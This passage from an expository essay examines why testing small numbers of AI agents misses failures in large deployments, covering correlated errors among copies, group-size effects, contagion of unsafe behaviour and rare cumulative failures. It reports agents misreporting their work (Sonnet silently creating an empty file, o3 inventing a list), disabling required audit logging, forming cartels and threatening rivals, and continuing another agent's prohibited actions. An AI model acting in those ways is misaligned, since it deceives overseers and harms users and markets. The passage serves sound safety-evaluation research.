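Copies of one template also cause problems by tending to make the same choice in the same situation. When Anthropic started 30 agents together and asked them to build a game, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop could choose any subject, yet several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, though they could have warned one another.

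A mistake shared by copies can defeat a safeguard. Suppose a company has three agents check each payment and follows the majority, and each agent is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so the two extra checks add nothing.

Similarity might also help copies cooperate. Hammond and colleagues discuss the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. A player facing its own copy could reason that it should cooperate because the copy will probably make the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. In Anthropic's repeated version of the game, the copies all settled on the same strategy, but it led them to betray one another at the same time,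 and they all did badly.

Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and errors were independent and spread evenly across the three wrong ones, the figure would be 33%.

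The same report describes a failure in a mixed group. In 2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which they share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet found no list, but it didn't say so and created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent more than eight hours each over four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them that there was no list.

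Either model's mistake might have been harmless alone. An invented list does little damage if the next agent reports it missing, and an empty file does little damage if nobody is looking for a list.

### Testing the system

Reid and colleagues conclude in the 2026 report that an organisation has to test the whole system. They recommend letting all the agents interact in a sandbox, in the arrangement the organisation plans to use, for many rounds, because failures between agents often take time to develop. They also recommend deliberately introducing faults, such as delayed replies, corrupted messages or two tools that contradict each other.

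Developers rarely run multi-agent tests before release. Anderson, writing in August 2026, found only two examples in the companies' system cards: a set of basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

Examining the parts separately can mislead investigators even after a failure. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), agents exchanged maintenance and test reports before configuring a piece of software. A rule required them to leave audit logging on, but they turned it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. The rate was 13% under neutral conditions and 40% when the agents had an incentive. But in another group task, agents had to confirm identity checks before approving refunds and data exports, and they followed that rule in all 1,800 decisions.

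In 61% of the 485 logging violations the researchers analysed, the cause was redundant, so removing one message at a time would not have revealed it. They instead looked for sets of messages. When they removed those sets and reran the same decisions, the violation rate fell from 98% to 9%. Removing the same number of messages, chosen for their high individual scores, reduced it only to 49%.

### Giving the canary a few peers

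Testing a few agents together would be well worth doing. Three copies produced the fight over the server in four hours, and three sellers were enough to form a cartel. If all three copies ran at 1,000 times normal speed and the server could keep up, the four-hour fight would take less than 15 seconds.

The easiest way to give the canary peers is to run more copies of it, but a test with only copies can miss failures that would appear in a mixed group. If Hammond and colleagues had tested the American-trained driving model only with copies of itself, they would presumably all have pulled over to the right and cleared the road.

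Copies may also be more cooperative with each other than with other agents. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of agents played a cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit strategies that had worked. Claude agents of that period cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time, while GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often stayed below 60%. A Claude canary surrounded by its own copies would therefore have met unusually cooperative peers.

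Some of the agents a copied mind meets after release will be hostile. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), researchers had agents arrange a meeting and replaced one honest agent with one that answered promptly but always had an excuse. The replacement often delayed the meeting beyond the requested week, because nobody had specified how many people had to attend or who could postpone it. A group of cooperative copies might never have exposed that gap.

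Testers can simulate some hostile peers. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. But the scripted scout lied at a fixed rate, whereas a real opponent could tell the truth until the stakes were high, or learn which lies worked.

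Training a model to resist such opponents can create other problems. According to Anderson, after Anthropic introduced such training, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic blamed this training together with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out of Opus 4.8's training. A developer who tested only for gullibility would have considered the cartel-forming model an improvement.

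Newer models have also improved unevenly, so a developer can't assume that the next model will cooperate as well as the last. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a game over 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes, but its game was still bad, as were all the others.

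Testing realistic mixtures of agents soon becomes impractical. If a canary might work with any three other agents, each running one of ten models, there are 220 possible groups with repeats allowed, and the list changes whenever a company updates its model. Hammond and colleagues add that developers might have to share unreleased models to test them together, which they may refuse to do for commercial reasons.

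A company may not know that its system includes outside agents. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues distinguishes systems in which one organisation controls every agent from those that include partners' agents under common rules or strangers' agents with no common rules. A customer-service agent designed to talk to people seems to belong to the first group until a customer sends an agent to complain on their behalf. The company's agent is then dealing with a stranger's agent, which the company did not include in its tests.

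## Failures that need a large population

Three copies were enough to start the fight over a server, so a small test could have caught it. Other failures appear only in much larger groups. Ten thousand interacting agents may behave badly even if ten agents with the same template and task behave well.

The critical population size, N_c, is the number of interacting agents above which a collective outcome changes in kind or becomes certain. A finite-size effect is a difference between small and large groups caused only by the number of members. Dividing the copies into separate groups smaller than N_c would prevent a failure that needs a large population, but it would not prevent a rare fault in single copies.

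### The naming game

The naming game is a simple model of how a group settles on a shared word with nobody in charge. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had language models play it. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match, whichever word it is, and loses 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group.

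In an earlier version of the paper (2025), Flint and colleagues also describe the classic game, which uses very simple agents. One agent says a word it knows. If its partner also knows the word, both forget all their other words. Otherwise, the partner learns it. When every agent leans slightly towards one word, a large enough group always settles on that word. Groups of language models can amplify a preference in the same way, but Flint and colleagues found that these groups can also develop a preference that no member had at the start, or reverse one that the members shared.

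They tested four models on eleven pairs of words. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", a single agent with no memories had no preference, but groups increasingly settled on "African" as they grew:

| Number of agents | Groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A tester who ran a single group of three agents would have had a 40% chance of seeing it settle on "White", which practically never happens with 1,000 agents.

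In another case, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The outcome became certain with only two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but finite-size effects persisted up to about 10,000 agents for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A tester therefore can't choose one group size that is large enough for every model and question. Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, said in an article by Quadir for City St George's, University of London, that testers have to cover a range of sizes.

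### Why chance matters less in a large group

An agent whose first choice is neutral can still help produce a biased group, because its later choices may be biased. After a failed match, for example, it might switch to "African" slightly more often than to "White". Over repeated meetings, this small difference gradually pushes the group in one direction.

In a small group, luck can easily outweigh that push. If ten neutral agents each choose a word, the share choosing "African" has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If "White" takes an early lead, it soon fills most of the agents' memories, and the group settles on it within a few rounds. Among 1,000 agents, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, so a lucky start seldom gives either word much of a lead, and the push has time to determine which word wins.

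Flint and colleagues describe the large group with a mean-field equation, which replaces individual agents with the share of agents in each possible state. Here a state is the content of an agent's memory. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents in state *k*, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

The term −*x*ₖ represents agents leaving state *k*, since each meeting updates an agent's memory. The double sum represents agents entering state *k*. For each pair of states *i* and *j*, the product of the two shares is the chance that an agent in state *i* meets one in state *j*. The sum multiplies this chance by *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*), the probability that the agent in state *i* then moves to state *k*.

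The equation describes an infinitely large population, so it has no random term and does not contain the number of agents. The simulations converge on its predictions once the population exceeds N_c. Full agreement on either word is an equilibrium, where agents enter and leave each state at the same rate. In most cases, either only agreement on the favoured word is stable, or both are stable but the population starts from a position that leads to the favoured one.

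Many large Llama populations never agreed on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", this is because neither agreement is stable under the equation, so the population drifts away from both.

With two words and five remembered meetings, an agent's memory has only 1,365 possible states. Flint and colleagues recorded each model's probability of choosing each word in every state, then simulated the large populations from those records instead of running 10,000 language models at once. Smaller groups of real models gave closely matching results, so this shortcut seems sound for the game, and one agent's answers are enough to predict the population. The shortcut would be much harder to use for agents that hold long conversations. In a variant where agents also gave brief reasons for their choices, biases still appeared and grew with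 the size of the group, but further testing is needed to show whether reversals also occur.

The biased outcomes are not harmful in themselves, since either word would work equally well. Flint and colleagues say they measured a mismatch between individuals and groups, not a departure from human values. Their populations also contained copies of only one model, and any agent could meet any other. The experiment provides strong evidence that a small group can be a poor guide to a large one, but only weak evidence of how often this will cause harm.

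### Small minorities in large populations

Once a population has agreed on a word, a minority that keeps using a different one may be able to change it. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues added committed agents, which always say the same word. They define an agreement's critical mass as the smallest share of committed agents that can overturn it.

As the population grew, the critical mass sometimes rose and sometimes fell before settling at a stable value. In small groups, it could vary substantially from run to run. A test with few agents may therefore make an agreement look harder or easier to overturn than it will be in a large population.

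The share of stubborn agents needed to change the population's word also depended heavily on which word it already used. In one pair of words tested with a DeepSeek model, 3% could switch the population from the first word to the second, but the opposite change took more than 63%. A tester needs at least 34 agents for a single stubborn one to make up less than 3% of them. In a million copies, 3% would be 30,000 agents. That is a large number for an outside attacker to supply, but a fault that affects one copy in thirty could easily produce it.

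An attacker might also succeed in stages, because some agreements that resist a direct challenge give way if the committed agents first move the population to a third word and then to their real target. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word needed a smaller total commitment than the direct change, but a tester who tries only direct challenges would miss the ones that did.

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of 100 to 2,000 agents that exchanged messages and traded in one market for 30 simulated days. In the main scenario, some agents ran a pump-and-dump scheme, promoting an asset to raise its price before selling it. The researchers counted a run as a collapse if the harmful information spread widely and the market also suffered a severe price distortion or shortage of liquidity.

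With 100 traders, the chance of a collapse reached 50% when 4.7% of them, or about five, were harmful. With 2,000 traders, it reached 50% when 2.2%, or 44, were harmful. Over the sizes tested, this critical share fell roughly in proportion to *N*^(−0.22), where *N* is the number of traders, so the critical number of harmful traders rose roughly in proportion to *N*^0.78.

Whether a larger population is safer therefore depends on where the harmful agents come from. Five attackers who join from outside do less damage in a larger market. Under the fitted formula, the same number of harmful traders causes about a tenth as much disruption among 2,000 traders as among 100. But a fault in a template tends to affect a fixed share of its copies. If 3% of copies turn harmful because of what their users ask them to do, a test with 100 copies would contain three harmful ones, fewer than the five needed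 for an even chance of collapse. A deployment of 2,000 would contain 60, well above the 44 needed for an even chance at that size.

This result is stronger evidence about markets and networks than about language models. Most of the simulated traders followed fixed rules, and language models controlled only a small number. When the researchers replaced the language models with fixed rules too, the critical share still fell as the population grew, although there were too few runs to estimate the trend precisely. Doubling the average number of connections between traders lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points, while making traders more conformist barely changed it. In a separate scenario, harmful agents traded with one another to create false activity, and the market did not collapse even when they made up 12% of the population.

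### Can a group become too large to agree?

Groups of language models may also lose the ability to agree as they grow. This is a failure if the agents need a common decision, such as which file format to use. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested this by giving agents two meaningless options. One at a time, each agent saw a list of every other agent's current choice and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and nobody told them to follow the majority.

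Most models followed the majority anyway. Let *m* be the difference between the numbers of agents supporting the two options, divided by the size of the group, so that *m* = 0 means an even split and *m* = 1 means that everyone supports the first option. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is approximately

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

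Even when all the others agree, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters in a group of *N* agents is about *N*e^(−2β). This number reaches one when β = ½ ln *N*. If β is smaller, at least one agent nearly always dissents, and the group reaches unanimity only by rare chance, after an average wait that grows exponentially with *N*.

For most models, β also fell once groups became large enough, which made agreement even harder. N_c is the group size at which the falling β meets the rising threshold. De Marzo and colleagues estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. These are all old models, and N_c generally rose with a model's ability.

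*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) argues that this critical size is a limit on what one agent can perceive. A model reading a list of 1,000 opinions may miss a slight majority but easily notices a majority of three to one. When Itkin added the totals for each side to the prompt, GPT-4o's β stopped falling as the group grew, and the limit disappeared. The totals also made the prompt one sentence longer, but the extra length seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

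Another of Itkin's tests fits the argument less well. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, the model's performance did not decline as the group grew. Itkin takes this as support, because it shows that longer prompts alone don't cause the decline. But it also suggests that the model can find the majority in a long list when asked. De Marzo and colleagues likewise found no major decline in simple counting tests, and concluded that the falling β was related to the social side of the task. Perhaps GPT-4o can count the opinions but does so carefully only when the question requires it.

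The dispute is partly about definitions. Itkin counts a group as having reached consensus if a lasting majority forms, while De Marzo and colleagues require unanimity. A lasting majority requires only that β exceed 1, whatever the size of the group. Itkin found that one DeepSeek model had a β of about 1.9 at every size and concluded that it had no critical size. By the formula for unanimity, its critical size would be about 45 agents. In a much larger group, about 97% of the agents would still hold the same opinion, but different agents would keep moving in and out of the remaining 3%, and the group would almost never be unanimous.

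Unanimity has a size limit even among agents whose perception never weakens. The limit is so low for GPT-4o because β falls, and that fall seems to come from how a single agent handles a long list. A tester could look for it without a large population, by showing one agent invented lists of different lengths.

Neither experiment shows how well large groups would handle practical work, because the agents had no correct answer to find and no tasks to divide. De Marzo told Öz that the results show only a basic ingredient of cooperation (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026).

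### Groups that agree on the wrong thing

Following the majority can also trap a group in an opinion that its members would not normally favour. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with groups of 50 agents and about 100 pairs of meaningful opinions. They added a bias, *h*, to the formula, making it P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}. If β is large and *h* is small, a group that starts with a big enough majority for the disfavoured opinion can keep that majority for a long time.

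For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where this can happen. On one of those pairs, the researchers temporarily added 35 agents that never changed their minds. The original 50 agents switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to its usual preference even after the researchers added and then removed 225 such agents.

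Larger groups should also take longer to escape from the disfavoured state by chance. In the corresponding model of a magnet, the average escape time grows exponentially with the number of members. Ten agents might recover during a short test, while 10,000 would stay stuck for as long as anyone watched. The experiment was not designed to measure this, so the prediction is based on the magnet formula, which fitted the agents' choices well in other respects.

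### Behaviour that spreads

A large population can also fail because one agent's behaviour spreads to others. An agent may read a colleague's plan to skip a safety check, adopt it, and leave its own notes for the next agent to find. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes the behaviour:

R = contacts × probability of adoption per contact.

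Suppose each contact with an affected agent has a 2% chance of passing on the behaviour. If each affected agent has 10 contacts, R, the average number of new cases each case causes, is 0.2. A single case then leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 cases in all, counting the original, and the behaviour soon disappears. If equally resistant agents have 100 contacts each, R is 2, and the number of new cases doubles at each step until too few unaffected agents remain.

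A test with 11 agents can't give any of them more than 10 different contacts, so it would never reveal the problem. A larger population raises R only if it gives each agent more contacts. If each of a million copies always works with the same ten colleagues, R is still 0.2. Each copy has many more contacts when all of them can read the same message board or shared folder.

Slow correction also raises R. An affected agent that passes work to five others a day has 10 contacts if somebody resets it after two days, and 100 if nobody notices for 20 days.

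Even when R is above 1, a particular outbreak may die out by luck. Let *q* be the probability that a chain started by one agent eventually ends. If that agent affects *k* others, the whole chain ends only if all *k* of their chains do, which has a probability of *q*ᵏ. If *k* follows a Poisson distribution with an average of R, averaging over all its possible values gives

*q* = e^(R(*q* − 1)).

For R = 1.5, the solution below 1 is *q* ≈ 0.417, so about 42% of outbreaks die out. In more than half of these, the first agent affects nobody at all. A developer who introduces one faulty agent, sees no spread and concludes that the population is safe may simply have been lucky. The closer R is to 1, the more trials the developer needs:

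| R | Chance that an outbreak dies out | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing one spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 82% | 16 |
| 1.5 | 42% | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 2 |

The table applies only if a tester can recognise an outbreak, which is difficult in a small group. With R = 1.1, an outbreak that takes hold typically reaches about 18% of a population whose members mix freely and can be affected only once. That would be about 176,000 agents in a million, but only three or four in a group of 20, where the outbreak would look much like one that had died out.

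### How readily agents continue unsafe work

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured one component of R, the chance that an agent adopts unsafe behaviour after encountering it. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, contains 20 scenarios such as releasing software, handling refunds and protecting medical records. Each agent faced three versions of every scenario: a normal task, a direct request to do something prohibited, and another agent's unfinished unsafe work with an instruction to continue. The researchers counted harm only if the agent carried out the prohibited action itself.

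| Model | Normal task | Direct request | After another agent's unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The GLM models are the most informative because they usually refused a direct request to do harm but were much more likely to do the same harm when another agent had already started it. A tester who gave them only normal tasks and direct requests would have thought them fairly safe. The result for Qwen shows little about exposure, because that model did nearly as much harm when someone simply asked.

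If an adoption rate of 40% held in real use, and every agent that adopted the behaviour also passed it on, three contacts per agent would give an R of 1.2. But the benchmark doesn't establish either condition. Wu and colleagues ran each scenario once in each form and tested a single handover, so they never observed a behaviour spreading from agent to agent. They also constructed the unsafe work themselves, and agents might respond differently to mistakes that arise naturally.

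The low rates of harm on normal tasks are uncertain too. The researchers calculate that seeing no harm in 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. The benchmark supports a narrower conclusion, that an agent's good behaviour on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of whether it will resist a bad example.

Wu and colleagues also checked for contact between separate runs in 14 public set-ups for testing agents, where runs should have no way to communicate. In one set-up, a program in one run's container (a sealed-off workspace on a shared machine) could send new information to another run over a default network. In another set-up, separate networks blocked the same attempt. The researchers supplied the address, so this doesn't show that an agent would find the connection unaided. But a developer who divides a population into small groups still has to check that the groups can't communicate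 with each other.

### Looking for collective behaviour on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, lets researchers study a large population outside the laboratory. Flint and colleagues, in their study of tipping, cite research in which Moltbook's agents formed communities around shared narratives. De Marzo and colleagues, in their work on conformity, cite findings that the platform's structure and statistics resemble those of human social networks.

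These patterns are not enough to show that the agents influence one another. Agents built on the same few models may tell similar stories without reading anyone else's, much as several agents in Anthropic's writing workshop independently chose the same title. Owners can also instruct their agents to post about a particular subject, so even a large, busy platform could contain very little collective behaviour. To separate influence from similarity, researchers would need to compare agents that can read other agents' posts with otherwise identical agents that can't. They would also need to repeat the comparison in communities of different sizes to learn whether the number of agents matters.

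### The San Francisco blackout

Agents that don't communicate can still cause trouble together if they all need the same limited resource. On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check before they proceed.

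The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, so they could clearly handle the situation one junction at a time. But so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waiting for answers added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in groups.

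Waymo doesn't give the number of cars or staff, but invented figures show how such a backlog can arise. Suppose 20 people each answer one request a minute, and a fleet has 1,000 cars. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes, so the staff get 10 requests a minute, half of what they can handle. During a blackout, each moving car asks once every 10 minutes, which at first makes 100 requests a minute. The backlog grows until about 800 cars are waiting and only 200 are still moving. Each car that asks for help then waits about 40 minutes for an answer.

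A fleet of 100 cars in the same blackout would produce only 10 requests a minute and have no such trouble. In general, if each moving car sends *a* requests a minute and the staff can answer *C* a minute, the backlog starts to build when the fleet exceeds

N_c = *C*/*a*.

Here N_c is 2,000 cars on an ordinary day and 200 during the blackout. A company that had tested a small fleet in a blackout and a large one on ordinary days would have passed both tests, because the failure needs a large fleet and a blackout together.

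The formula assumes that the number of staff stays the same as the fleet grows. If the company had always employed one person for every 50 cars, a fleet of 100 would have had two people to answer 10 requests a minute and would also have failed. The problem would then come from many cars needing help at once, whatever the size of the fleet. Waymo's account suggests that size did matter. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, that they worked during smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to its current scale. It is also giving the cars more information about outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

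The cars may have made the delays worse by blocking one another, and Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points to images of this happening. Staff might then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case. Smith also suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith offers this as speculation, and Waymo's account neither confirms nor rules it out.

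### A queue full of requests

In an Anthropic experiment, agents overloaded a system with limited capacity that they had to get jobs through. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

Frequent requests help a single agent get the next free place almost as soon as one appears, but they stop helping when every agent makes them. The requests then use up capacity without creating more places, and an agent that slows down on its own falls behind the others. Copies of one template are especially likely to have this problem because they tend to think of the same strategy. Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules, but says this would depend on their instructions and on how willing the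 model is to cooperate.

Anthropic does not report how many agents took part, so the experiment doesn't show how large a group must be before the failure appears. Its game-building experiment shows the effect of group size more clearly, because it repeated the same task with groups of 10 to 80 agents. As the groups grew, the agents merged a smaller share of the code changes they proposed, and the decline was steepest for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The number of pairs of agents whose work might conflict rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 3,160 in a group of 80. A developer who tested either of those two models in a group of 10 would have greatly overestimated the share of changes that a group of 80 would merge.

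## Failures that build up with total exposure

A fault that occurs once in ten million customer messages will probably not appear in any test, but a million copies that each answer 100 messages a day will produce it about ten times a day. This happens even if the copies never interact, because it depends only on cumulative exposure, the total number of exposures over time, over copies, or both.

"Cumulative" can mean that something builds up in any of these places:

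- **Across separate copies:** no copy changes, but their rare failures add up.
- **Inside one copy:** its memories and notes gradually change how it behaves.
- **In something that all copies share:** for instance, the text they publish becomes training data for later models.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

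(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A million copies with 100 exposures each per day have 100 million exposures a day, so the clean test is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures a day.

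To lower the limit to one failure a day, the tester needs 300 million trials without a failure, which is three days of exposure for the whole population. If the exposures come from the canary's own computing, a canary running at 1,000 times normal speed completes 100,000 trials a day and needs more than eight years. Three thousand such canaries could finish in a day, but if hardware needs grow in proportion to speed, they would need three times as much hardware as the million copies.

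The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. OpenAI has tried to ensure this by having a new model answer real conversations from an earlier model's deployment. Even so, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. At 100 million exposures a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur nearly 3,000 times a day. They add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10% by the exposure formula.

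Asking a question once can also hide a failure, because a model chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests with no tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. These are old models, but a million copies of a model given the same question also draw a million answers from one distribution.

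### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Near misses can be more informative than a count of failures, just as engineers could use the dimming of the light-emitting diodes to predict failures that had not happened yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They plot these against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

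Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. A tenfold rise in rarity has reduced the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold rise reduces it by another third, to about 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A tester who read one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

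Jones and colleagues tried this on older Claude models, mostly by forecasting whether queries would get the models to give instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large.

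They never forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 10,000 trials to 100 million exposures a day is a 10,000-fold increase on the first day alone. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when real users ask for different things.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. A forecast can be too low because deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred.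 The forecast is then based only on ordinary prompts. A better forecasting method wouldn't help if a model's responses to ordinary prompts reveal little about its responses to the rare kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until the forecast fits it. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. But a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In a game where the model had to protect a password, training without a safeguard improved the forecast while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method prevents this by ignoring any training signal that would raise a risk score.

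Other researchers make rare failures easier to sample. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times likelier than the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unaltered and concentrates sampling on half-finished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

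Such methods reduce the number of trials, but the tester still has to know what real exposures will look like. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026) can estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers from as few as 200 evaluations, but they warn that their figures depend on artificially generated prompts and are not estimates of deployment rates.

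### A vaccine that passed its trials

Medicine has the same problem when a treatment's side effect is too rare for a trial to detect. RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. American regulators approved it on August 31, 1998. By July 7, 1999, doctors had reported 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October, by which time there were 101 confirmed cases, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*.

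*Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that a few vaccinated infants developed intussusception during the trials, but the difference was not statistically significant and the trials were not designed to measure this risk. The package insert listed it as a possible side effect. *Rotavirus Vaccines* puts the final estimate at one case in every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants.

At a risk of one in 10,000, a trial that vaccinated 10,000 infants would have a 37% chance of producing no extra cases. By the rule of three, vaccinating 30,000 would give a 95% chance of at least one. But one case would prove little, because intussusception also occurs without the vaccine. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives the usual American rate as 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infants in the first year of life. Investigators therefore need enough cases to show an excess over that rate.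 AI developers have the same difficulty when a new fault looks like an ordinary error.

The makers of the two successor vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* notes that these trials should have revealed a risk as large as RotaShield's, and they found none. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that, after licensing, studies in some countries found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, if half of the 60,000 infants received the vaccine, a trial would have contained less than one extra case. The trials therefore could not rule out a risk several times smaller than RotaShield's.

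### Agents that change as they run

Cumulative exposure can also change an individual copy. An agent that works for months may keep notes, summarise old conversations to save space, and retrieve past records. This changes the text it works from, even though its weights stay the same.

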